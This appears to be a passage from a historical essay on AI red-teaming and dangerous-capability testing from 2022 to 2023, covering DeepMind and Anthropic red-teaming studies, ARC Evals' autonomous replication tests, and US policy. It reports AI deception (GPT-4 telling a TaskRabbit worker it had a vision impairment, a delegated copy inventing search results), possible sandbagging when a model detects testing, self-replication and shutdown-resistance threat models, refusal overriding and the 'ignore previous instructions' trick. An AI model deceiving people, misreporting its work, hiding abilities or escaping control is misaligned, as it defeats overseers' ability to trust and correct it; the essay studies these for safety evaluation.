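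OpenAI then introduced a technique for requests such as "firefighter" that mention neither race nor gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users became 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The ratio alone is hard to interpret, since it could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, researchers who experimented with the tool noticed that it seemed to be adding words such as "black" and "female" to people's requests without telling them. If they were right, the technique made the pictures more diverse without reducing the model's bias.

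The AI Incident Database also filed OpenAI's own system card as a report of harm, under *Incident 179*. Publishing a product's faults gives critics evidence, but OpenAI kept using the format. It released the GPT-4 system card and, a few months later, the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which cites earlier model cards and system cards as the examples it followed.

### Two experiments in 2022

Red-teaming also became a research method that year. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used one model to attack another in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. A second copy of Gopher wrote questions for the chatbot, and a smaller model judged whether each answer was offensive.

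In the simplest version, the researchers gave the question-writer the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and had it generate 500,000 questions. The chatbot gave offensive answers to 18,444 of them (3.7%). The researchers then trained the question-writer with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more of a chosen reward, and rewarded it for drawing out offensive answers. The rate of offensive answers rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the question-writer had settled on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Training the question-writer to stay closer to its earlier style made the questions more varied but less effective.

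Both rates are for the same chatbot and differ only because the attacker was different, so neither shows how often the chatbot would offend ordinary users.

The method also found other faults. In 1,709 answers the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. When the researchers generated 100,000 questions that asked for a phone number, 3,206 answers contained one, and some of the numbers belonged to real helplines that had nothing to do with the conversation. Human testers had missed some of the offensive material. Of the 100 phrases that most often signalled an offensive answer, 37 did not appear in an earlier collection of attacks by people. The method's main weakness is that the smaller model judges the answers, so any harm it fails to recognise counts as a pass. Perez and colleagues therefore recommended the method to supplement human testing.

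For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic hired 324 US crowdworkers to talk with a chatbot and try to make it say harmful things. The workers made 38,961 attacks. At every turn, the chatbot offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a scoring model that predicts which replies people find harmful.

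The chatbots came in three sizes, with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, and four types:

- a plain language model
- a model that had seen 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant
- a model that drafted 16 replies and showed the worker the two that the scoring model rated least harmful
- a model that Anthropic had trained, by reinforcement learning from human feedback, to get good ratings from the scoring model

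Ganguli and colleagues measured an attack's success by the worker's rating, from 0 to 4, and by the scoring model's rating of the chatbot's worst reply. By the scoring model's ratings, the models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, and the other types did not. This main finding needs some caution, because Anthropic had trained those models to do well on the same score, and the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The models that drafted 16 replies were the hardest to attack, perhaps because they tended to dodge the question.

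The sample conversations had worked well in Anthropic's earlier tests with a fixed set of prompts, but they made no noticeable difference against people who could adapt. This is the best argument for red-teaming from either experiment, because the benchmark had not revealed the weakness.

The researchers did not define harm, and left that to the workers. To find out whether people agreed on what a successful attack was, they had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the conversations again, and calculated a standard measure of agreement called kappa:

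kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The raters' kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. The workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful. Two people who guessed at that rate would agree about 55% of the time (0.35² + 0.65² ≈ 0.55), so a kappa of 0.49 corresponds to agreement on roughly 77% of attacks.

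The choice of attackers also affected the results. About 50 of the workers made 80% of the attacks. Some reused one insult template with a word changed, which made sense because most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained on Python code. When workers asked about explosives or drugs, Anthropic could not be sure the workers knew enough chemistry to judge whether the answers would work.

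Anthropic published the attacks, so that other developers could run them against their own models. Used that way, they are close to a benchmark.

### Why companies did this unasked

The best-documented motive for red-teaming is to find faults that lose companies money and embarrass them. Perez and colleagues begin with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. Anthropic also used the choices crowdworkers made during the attacks as training data for safer models. The cost was modest. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that the crowdworkers' pay came to at least $60,000, and the full cost, including engineers and computing, to at least ten times that.

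Reputation mattered too. Brundage and colleagues wrote in their 2020 report that developers needed to earn trust, and that knowing a lab had a red team could make its safety claims more believable. This gives a company more reason to announce a red team than to publish the results. Ganguli and colleagues listed bad press among the reasons against releasing their data, and observed that most organisations have strong incentives to keep such findings private. They released the data anyway, and argued that doing so suited Anthropic's legal status as a public benefit corporation.

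There is less evidence for these years that companies wanted to head off regulation, though they knew it might come. The 2020 report mentions new laws that would constrain developers and offers to inform those laws. OpenAI's staff spoke about the GPT-2 release in Congress and worked on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include the large technology companies. But the 2020 report also says that private audits should complement government regulation, not replace it, which would be an odd position if the aim was to avoid regulation. Feffer and colleagues argue that public talk of red-teaming serves more to calm regulators than to solve problems, but their evidence comes mostly from 2023, when governments had started asking for red-teaming. Companies could benefit from having a practice ready for officials to adopt even if they hadn't created it for that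 purpose.

### What the word committed anyone to

Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreement on what red-teaming was. Some exercises had one round and others had many. Crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two companies reported six or seven months of testing. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none reported the full cost. There was no agreed rule for how long a team had to look for problems before it could stop. They concluded that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater". They also cited a 2023 policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, which called for concrete definitions of harm and for other kinds of evaluation alongside red-teaming.

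All six exercises found problems, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The lack of such a decision is less damning because the six include the DeepMind and Anthropic experiments, which were research studies, not reviews before a launch. Feffer and colleagues also concede that in every case red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Practitioners accept part of the criticism. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red-teaming and describes attacks on whole products instead of models alone, which is closer to the security tradition. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* likewise says that the company does not judge a model's outputs in isolation. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025)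 gives an example of red-teaming's benefits. Testers found that they could get past a DALL-E filter on sexual images by describing things that merely looked similar, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before release.

These replies answer the complaint that the target was too narrow, and they show that companies sometimes act on what they learn. They don't provide a common definition, and researchers were still working on one part of that definition in November 2026, when *What Counts as Attack Success* appeared.

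They also don't create a duty to act. Feffer and colleagues point out that a company's own red team has conflicting interests and so may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it usually have no power to block one. They found that developers' public responses to reported flaws were generally muted. In a rare exception, researchers told OpenAI that they could extract training data from ChatGPT. After they published their paper 90 days later, OpenAI changed the product and revised its terms of use to forbid the attack.

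## The first tests for dangerous capabilities, 2022 and 2023

The red teams of 2022 mostly looked for text that would offend people, leak private data or embarrass a company. A few researchers feared much worse harms, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping someone kill thousands of people. They could learn little from existing benchmarks and red teams about how close AI systems were to causing such harms, so they built new tests from parts of both.

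Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, led ARC Evals, one of the first groups to try to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. It was a team at a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In early 2023 Barnes explained its approach at an effective altruism conference, to an audience that already knew the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Barnes proposed that someone should have the job of checking whether each new model was going to kill everyone.

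Barnes argued that few people would build a catastrophic model on purpose. More likely, they would wrongly believe it was safe, or they would know it was risky but expect a competitor to do something just as dangerous if they held back. A good test could correct the mistaken belief and give competitors a definite line at which all of them could promise to add safeguards.

While most other groups were building cheap, automatic tests for early signs of danger, ARC Evals did slow, labour-intensive work to find out whether a current model was already dangerous, or nearly so. In that respect, its early work was closer to red-teaming than to benchmarking.

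### The replication test

ARC Evals concentrated on autonomous replication. It asked whether people could get a model, with further training if necessary, to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown on the open internet.

The team began with a threat model, an account of how the harm would come about. A thief might steal a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with suitable computers can use to run the model. Or a program that relies on the model might go unnoticed among a company's millions of customers. Either way, the model would get money, rent servers and start more copies of itself, until people could no longer find and switch off all of them. Barnes chose this threat because many imagined catastrophes include such a stage, and because it would probably come before some other threats. For example, a model that could redesign itself into something far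 more intelligent should first be able to make a small change to its own program without breaking it.

The team derived subtasks from the threat model. The AI model would have to rent a server, install a language model on it and run it. It might have to write a convincing scam message or build a fake website to get money or passwords, and it might have to hire people for physical jobs. The team also tested whether the AI model could improve the code through which it used a computer.

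A language model only produces text, so the team wrote a short program, called scaffolding, to turn the text into actions. The scaffolding accepted three commands. "Bash" ran code on a server and returned the result. "Reasoning" only let the model write out intermediate steps. "Delegate" started a new copy of the model and gave it part of the task.

Barnes could share little of the team's work publicly, and illustrated the method with text-davinci-003, then one of OpenAI's most capable public models. The task was to change the scaffolding so that each prompt showed how much room was left in the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. A capable model would find the code, read it, add the feature, test it and switch to the new version.

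text-davinci-003 started well. It delegated a sensible first step, which was to find where the code already mentioned the context window. The new copy ran a reasonable search and saved the results to a file. The search had found nothing, so the file was empty. The copy opened it, reported that it had found matches, and wrote a summary of them that it had made up. The copy that had delegated the job then had only this invented summary to work from.

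Further training might have fixed that fault. But text-davinci-003 also confused the server with the weights and the scaffolding, lost track of long tasks, and quite often disabled itself, for example by deleting all the files on its server. Barnes did not think further training alone would get it through the task. Still, testers could now name the steps at which a language model failed to replicate, when a few years earlier it would hardly have made sense to ask whether one could.

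Human testers had three jobs. They played the outside world whenever a real action would have been illegal, harmful or slow, for example by answering a scam email as a victim might. They judged whether the model had completed a task when no program could check. They also corrected some of the model's mistakes to measure the safety margin, meaning how far the model was from succeeding alone. A model that finishes a task once testers have fixed three mistakes is close to succeeding alone, but it is further away if five new kinds of failure appear after those fixes.

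### ARC's test of GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, and eventually engaged more than 50. The *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, describes ARC's early access as part of this "expert red teaming". It takes its definition of red-teaming from the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues and cites earlier model cards and system cards as its inspiration. These statements are very direct evidence for the historical claim in the continuity argument.

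Some of the other experts compared GPT-4 with search engines on questions about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In some cases GPT-4 saved them several hours of research. These comparisons were an informal forerunner of the uplift study.

ARC gave GPT-4 a scaffolding program, a little money and an account with a language model service, and tested whether this system could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces of activity, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. ARC found the versions it tested "ineffective" at autonomous replication.

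OpenAI acknowledged that ARC could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for the tasks, and did not have the final version. The earlier versions had struggled partly because of their shorter context window and weaker problem-solving, both of which were improved in the final version. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make a reliable judgement. OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting for either. ARC Evals wrote on its website that it had not yet completed what it considered an authoritative evaluation of any model.

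In one famous episode, GPT-4 needed a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether GPT-4 was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much help GPT-4 had. The prompt told it to hire a human and supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. A researcher operated the browser, typing and clicking as the model directed. When GPT-4 met a CAPTCHA and proposed delegating it to another copy of itself, the researcher replaced that step with a hint to ask the worker. The attempt still failed, because the CAPTCHA had expired by the time GPT-4 submitted the answer. GPT-4 produced the lie itself, so the episode is fair evidence that the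 model could deceive someone without being told to, but with this much help it is poor evidence that GPT-4 could run such a scheme alone.

The team later stopped giving hints. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes its tests of four agents on 12 tasks. Three of the agents were built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. Researchers overrode refusals, for example by replacing "I cannot complete this task" with "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", but did not help an agent that was stuck.

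Of the 48 combinations of agent and task, nine ended in success and three in partial success. All nine successes were on the four easiest tasks, which were finding a password in a file, making a phone call, listing the top BBC articles and looking something up on Wikipedia. No agent created a Bitcoin wallet and kept access to it. In the phishing task, one agent researched the wrong person and another guessed the victim's email address. Several agents got stuck repeating the same failed command.

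The team concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate, but that the tests could not rule out replication by agents in the near future. It also found that the released GPT-4 completed a few more of the tasks than an early version. OpenAI had trained the released version to be more helpful and less harmful, which seems to have also made it better at the steps of replication. The models ARC tested before the launch were therefore probably weaker than the released one.

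### The argument from inability

ARC Evals gave "This AI model can't autonomously replicate" as an example of a safety argument, meaning a simple, testable case that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the talk, Barnes had said that the only reason to feel safe about current models was their inability to do dangerous things. When the team tried to get text-davinci-003 to do such things, it attempted them and failed rather than refusing.

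The argument has this form:

1. To cause harm H, a model must be able to do X.
2. This model cannot do X.
3. Therefore this model cannot cause H.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any weakness must be in a premise. *Safety Cases* (2024) breaks the premises into the claims a developer would have to defend. Its title comes from the structured arguments that some industries must give regulators.

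Premise 1 requires the testers to know every realistic route to the harm. An attacker or the model itself may find a route they missed. Other people can also supply an ability the model lacks. A model that can't get past a CAPTCHA can hire someone who can, and a criminal who wants the model to spread can rent the first server for it. The premise also limits what the argument covers, since a model that can't replicate could still explain to a terrorist how to make a virus.

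Premise 2 is hard to support because nobody can safely release a model to see whether it takes over servers. Testers use substitute tasks instead, and they need to show that a model that fails these would also fail to take over servers. One of ARC's 12 tasks was to count the dogs in a picture. All four agents failed it, but a program could presumably spread across the internet without this ability.

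A model may also fail because testers elicited its abilities poorly. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers found that prompting it to write out its reasoning step by step could greatly improve its answers. *Safety Cases* recommends training the model on human demonstrations of the task and checking whether it still fails, but lists several ways this could mislead. For example, the demonstrations may be too few, or the model may be able to do the task by a method they don't show. Barnes told Filan (2024), in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, "We don't have good evidence of upper bounds." The record on GPT-4 was fairly reassuring, though. The team had forecast how often the public would get GPT-4 to do things the testers had thought impossible, and it happened less often than they expected.

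Finally, the model must still lack dangerous capabilities after release, when its developer updates it and users connect it to new tools. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further.

*Safety Cases* therefore recommends a wide safety margin, measured on easier versions of the dangerous task or on its parts. For example, suppose replication takes ten independent steps and the model gets one attempt at each. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it will complete all ten about once in 1,000 runs (0.5^10 ≈ 0.001). At 90% per step, it will complete them about 35% of the time. Testing the steps would show steady progress, while testing the whole chain would show almost none for a long time and then a sudden jump.

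*Safety Cases* rates the inability argument as practical and potentially strong, but says it scales poorly to more capable systems, since a model that could do half of all intellectual work could probably also replicate itself. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise expects developers to rely on inability at first. Once models cross the thresholds, it expects developers to need other arguments, such as that safeguards would contain the model.

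For replication, models are now close to that point or past it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' success rate on hour-long software tasks had risen from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests.

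Researchers still dispute how much such results prove, because the substitute tasks can overstate or understate what a model can do. *ANCHOR* (2026) cites work by Pan and colleagues as confirming that 11 of 32 systems could already replicate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) considers Pan and colleagues' 2025 study weak evidence because it did not demonstrate the full process, and contrasts it with another study that found current models fell short. Neither study had a model find resources, evade detection and keep spreading without human help.

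### A framework for extreme risks

In May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out how such tests could fit into company decisions and regulation. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC. Six of them, including Jack Clark and Yoshua Bengio, had also worked on the 2020 report that recommended red teams and bounties.

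Developers already tested models for bias, toxic language and the recitation of copyrighted text. Shevlane and colleagues proposed "extending this toolbox" to harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Very few existing tests covered harms that large.

They wanted developers to find out whether a model could cause such harm and whether it was inclined to. For the first they listed nine dangerous capabilities:

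- attacking computer systems
- deceiving people
- persuading and manipulating them
- gaining political influence
- acquiring or building weapons
- making long-term plans
- building new AI systems
- knowing its own situation, including whether it is in a test
- spreading itself, as in ARC's test

For the second, Shevlane and colleagues proposed alignment evaluations, a kind of propensity evaluation. These would look for behaviour such as resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody had given the model. They expected these evaluations to be the harder kind to build, because a model that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another. They therefore suggested that developers treat any model with enough dangerous capabilities to cause extreme harm as highly dangerous, on the assumption that someone will misuse it or that it will act against its developer's wishes.

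The paper proposed that testing start before training, with smaller models whose results might predict those of the larger one. Testing would continue at intervals during training, and before and after release. The developer would run tests, outside researchers would get access to the model, and independent auditors would judge whether it was safe to release. Worrying results could lead the developer to change its training methods, train a smaller model, restrict the release or stop. Developers would tell one another and regulators about serious findings. The paper also asked policymakers to require outside audits of highly capable models and to write such tests into the regulation of AI releases.

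"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) also contains many of the objections that critics later raised. Testers may not think of every threat, and some abilities appear only in larger models. A model might behave well because it can tell it is being tested. Companies might train models to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen had designed cars to pass emissions tests. People might trust good results too much and release a dangerous model. Shevlane and colleagues called testing necessary but "not sufficient", and they left out harms that depend mainly on how society uses AI and harms from models that do important jobs badly.

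### What changed from benchmarks and red-teaming

The new tests kept many practices from benchmarking. Barnes described to Filan a protocol in which testers use one set of practice tasks to remove accidental failures and a separate set for the real test. DARPA had divided its speech recordings in a similar way. Shevlane and colleagues also recommended keeping some tests private. The UK institute, AISI, later turned the replication test into a benchmark, *RepliBench*.

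The first tests for dangerous capabilities borrowed outside experts, open-ended probing, reliance on human judgement and the system card from red-teaming. But red teams look for faults that engineers can fix, such as insults or leaked phone numbers. The ability to rent a server and install software on it is not a fault of that kind, because customers want it too. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous uses, but ARC's testers overrode refusals by hand because someone who stole the weights could probably remove the refusals too.

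Barnes's team began with a harm and worked back to tasks, whereas benchmark designers often began with data that was easy to collect or label. To explain why this was worth the trouble, Barnes told Filan that a medical exam is a reasonable guide to how good a doctor a person will be, but a much poorer guide for a model, whose strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's.

The largest change was in what a good score meant. Under DARPA, a team that did well could hope for more money and the respect of its rivals, so every team tried hard to get the most out of its system. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer whose system scores high may have to delay the release or pay for safeguards. A half-hearted attempt lowers the score and makes the launch easier. Developers therefore had less reason to get the most out of their systems, a process known as elicitation, and someone had to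 insist that they do it.

Companies also have an incentive to score high, because a high score advertises a powerful product. Barnes worried that people would compete for higher scores even though the tests measured something bad. The 2023 report on the 12 tasks numbered the agents in its results table instead of naming their models, which made it harder to turn the results into a contest.

Benchmarks also needed only to rank systems, while the new tests were supposed to show when a model had crossed a danger threshold. Barnes (2024), in *METR Updates & Research Directions*, said the team wanted a score that rises with danger, with a particular value at which a developer needs safeguards. ARC Evals had not settled where the threshold was in its early work. After the 12-task report, one of its researchers published *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a self-described "rough attempt" at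 a more concrete threshold, and compared its status to that of a talk at a lab meeting.

### Weaknesses that Barnes listed

Barnes told the 2023 audience that the replication test had several weaknesses. It would miss a model that could help build a biological weapon but couldn't operate a computer by itself, and a chatbot that nudged millions of users in the same direction. A year later the team, by then an independent non-profit called METR, published an example protocol. It still covered only risks from autonomous systems, and METR recommended separate tests for other risks (METR, 2024).

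The test also depended heavily on people, which made it expensive and subjective. Barnes was not troubled by the expense and thought a few percent of the cost of training a model would be reasonable. Subjectivity was a bigger problem for anything that might become a rule, because an auditor who disliked a company could mark its model more harshly. Barnes's remedy was to write down the human's role in as much detail as possible and accept that some discretion would remain.

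Testing could also do harm by alerting criminals or start-ups to what models could do, or by leading to leaks of the team's methods for drawing out a model's capabilities. ARC Evals therefore kept its methods private by default and set up a committee, described in *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, to check that its work did not impose unreasonable risks on the public.

More problems came up as the tasks got harder. Barnes told Filan that a research engineer from Anthropic scored nothing on one of the team's tasks after spending the whole time on an ambitious method that didn't work. If an expert can fail for that reason, a model's failure is hard to interpret too. Barnes later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that a model that reasons at length out of the testers' sight could also work out that it is being tested and play down its abilities. Open Philanthropy,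 a foundation that funds AI safety research, concluded that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

### The plan for adoption

Barnes also had a plan for getting the tests into use. Safety researchers would write a good set of standards before policymakers became heavily involved, and friendly AI companies would sign up to it. The researchers would then ask governments to make the finished scheme mandatory, since people are usually happy to use work that someone else has already done. Rules on nuclear power and gene editing showed that regulation could have very large effects, though not always good ones, and Barnes thought a ready-made scheme would be more likely to target the right things.

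Barnes argued that companies had reason to agree, since any reasonable person would accept a rule that stopped them only from building something that would kill everyone. Companies were reluctant because measurement was bad and they didn't trust the auditors, and better tests could help with both. A promise that took effect only if a model showed signs of danger would also be easier to get, since a company that expected no such signs for years could sign without changing its plans. ARC Evals was already working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and was considering voluntary standards under which a model that could replicate would need strong protection against theft, close monitoring and evidence that it did what its users and developers intended.

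The plan partly supports the continuity argument and partly changes it. Barnes expected governments to take over a practice that companies had already accepted, as the argument describes. But the practice was new, and its creators feared a catastrophe and deliberately designed something that companies could sign and officials could copy. A company that signs a conditional promise because it thinks the danger is remote has also shown little about what it will do when the danger arrives, and the later company safety policies had the same weakness.

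Barnes hoped the plan would hold back dangerous AI for about a year, at a time when models would be capable enough to help with the research on making them safe.

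## How governments adopted company testing practice in 2023

Barnes planned for AI companies to accept testing first and for governments to make it compulsory later. In 2023, companies accepted testing within months of GPT-4's release, but governments hardly began to make it compulsory. Between May and November, US senators questioned the companies' chief executives, the White House negotiated pledges with the companies, and more than 2,000 people attacked the companies' chatbots at a hackers' convention. President Biden then signed an executive order on AI, and the UK opened a government institute to test models.

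### The Senate hearings

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Several senators regretted that Congress had done so little about social media and wanted to act sooner on AI. In the official record, the Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Richard Durbin marvels that large companies had come to "plead with us to regulate them".

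Altman began by describing what OpenAI already did. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) lists more than six months of testing GPT-4, red-teaming by outside experts, a preliminary evaluation by ARC and a new bounty programme for security holes. In his spoken testimony, he said that outside experts conducted "detailed reviews and independent audits" before each release. He wrote only that they gave "feedback", and nothing in the written testimony amounts to an audit of GPT-4.

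Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which two or three rules they would make. Altman wanted an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences, a set of dangerous-capability tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. His example was a test of whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild". ARC had tested for this, but OpenAI had described that test two months earlier as too preliminary for a reliable judgement.

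The other witnesses were Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for new medicines, and an agency that could recall products. Montgomery opposed a new agency. She preferred rules for particular uses of AI, with companies reporting the results of bias tests on risky systems. All three witnesses proposed some kind of testing, but they disagreed about whether anyone should have the power to stop a release.

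The senators took their examples mostly from outside the AI companies. Lindsey Graham talked about nuclear power plants and ladders. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked about independent laboratories that would issue scorecards similar to nutrition labels. He also pointed to NIST's test of facial recognition systems, in which companies submit their programs and NIST runs them on photographs the companies haven't seen. This follows the DARPA tradition of using a public examiner and withheld data. In the same tradition, Marcus warned that outsiders can't tell how well a model handles anything new unless they know what it was trained on.

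Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) recommends a "testing and auditing regime" in which new models would "have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release. Amodei's main evidence came from six months of red-teaming, in which Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts studied whether AI systems could supply the hard steps in using biology to cause harm, the ones that people can't learn from Google or textbooks. The systems could supply some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei expected that they might supply all of them in two or three years.

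Amodei wanted the law to require such tests for all models and to set standards the models must meet. In his testimony, he conceded that this might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and said the slowdown might be necessary. He also described the science of testing AI as "in its infancy", much less developed than for cars and aeroplanes, and explained that it is hard to learn what a model may do wrong without releasing it widely.

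### The voluntary commitments

Four days before Amodei's testimony, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made pledges to the White House. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists their eight commitments, the first of which is to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The tests were to cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, a model's use of tools, its ability to copy itself, and social harms such as bias.

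Much of this was familiar. The companies also promised to publish reports on each important new model's abilities, limits and test results, which is roughly what a system card contains, and to pay outsiders who found weaknesses through bounties or prizes. The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues had recommended both red teams and bounties. Diamond (2023) reported in *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* that most of the seven already ran internal red teams, and that White House officials acknowledged that some companies were already following some of the commitments. For the first time, all seven agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release.

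Other commitments went further beyond existing practice. The companies promised to give access to unreleased model weights only to staff who needed it, and to watch for insiders who might steal them. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and to share information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments. According to Amodei's testimony, Anthropic was already piloting similar information sharing with other labs.

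The White House and the companies had worked on the text since a meeting in May, and officials also consulted AI safety and ethics experts from outside industry. The final text had no enforcement mechanism. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that it didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

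Where a July commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which the text defined by models including GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2. A company could therefore sign without having to test anything it was already selling, and one that trailed the leaders might never have a model that the commitment covered. In September eight more companies joined, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the comparison to the signing company's own most advanced model.

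Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff in charge of AI policy, called the companies' commitments "a bridge to where we need to go". They were to last until regulation on much the same issues came into force. He told Diamond that outside red-teaming would "help pave the way for government oversight and regulation", which is very close to Barnes's plan.

### The public test at DEF CON

The May meeting had also produced a plan for a public test, which took place in August at DEF CON, a yearly hackers' convention in Las Vegas. People could attack models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reports that 2,244 people had more than 17,000 conversations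 with eight models on 21 topics in two and a half days.

Contestants took on set challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a hidden credit card number, and submitted the attempts they wanted judged. The organisers received 2,702 submissions. ITPro Today gives the share that succeeded in various categories:

- faulty mathematics: 76%
- false geography: 61%
- revealing the card number or granting control of a fictitious firm's network: more than half
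- false legal information: 45%
- treating a minority group more favourably than a majority group: 40%
- asserting that one group of people is worth less than another: 24%
- excusing human rights violations, such as forced child labour: 20%

These are not failure rates for ordinary use, since contestants chose which attempts to submit, about one for every six conversations.

Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 tries. If the tries were independent, its true success rate was probably no higher than about 0.5% (0.995^580 ≈ 0.05). Questions containing a false assumption worked far better. Qatar is not a significant iron producer, but when a contestant asked how its position as the world's biggest affected the world economy, the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, concluded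 that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm people's false beliefs.

The organisers published these results in 2024, too late to influence the policies of 2023. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, written for the White House science office on 29 August, Mislove (2023) said that the results were still being analysed, but also that the event had shown red-teaming could "successfully be adapted at scale" to AI. Officials had evidently made up their minds about red-teaming before they knew the results of its largest public trial.

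Mislove describes red-teaming as a method from cybersecurity and doesn't mention the AI companies' earlier exercises. The science office helped design the challenge, which drew on two government documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The companies supplied the models, and employees of Google and Cohere co-wrote the final report, but the government contributed some of the challenge's content.

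CyberScoop wrote that the event had exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems and shown how hard it would be to build a red-teaming industry. The government continued with public tests. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a NIST pilot in autumn 2024 that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people to attack three language models.

### Executive Order 14110

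Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023). The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, whose definition OpenAI reused for GPT-4, had called it a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". The wording is too similar to be a coincidence, and it is the best evidence in the official texts of 2023 that government adopted the field's practice.

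The drafters also left out the flaws in a plan or an organisation that the 2020 report's definition had included, so the new definition covers the model but not the company that runs it. They added that the testing often takes place "in collaboration with developers".

The order also requires the Department of Energy to build tools for testing models, "using existing solutions where possible", and to consult AI companies and third-party evaluators. Within 270 days, NIST must write guidelines for red-teaming and start work on "guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities".

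The main new duty required companies developing the largest models to tell the government about their training plans, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming. Until NIST's guidelines were ready, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

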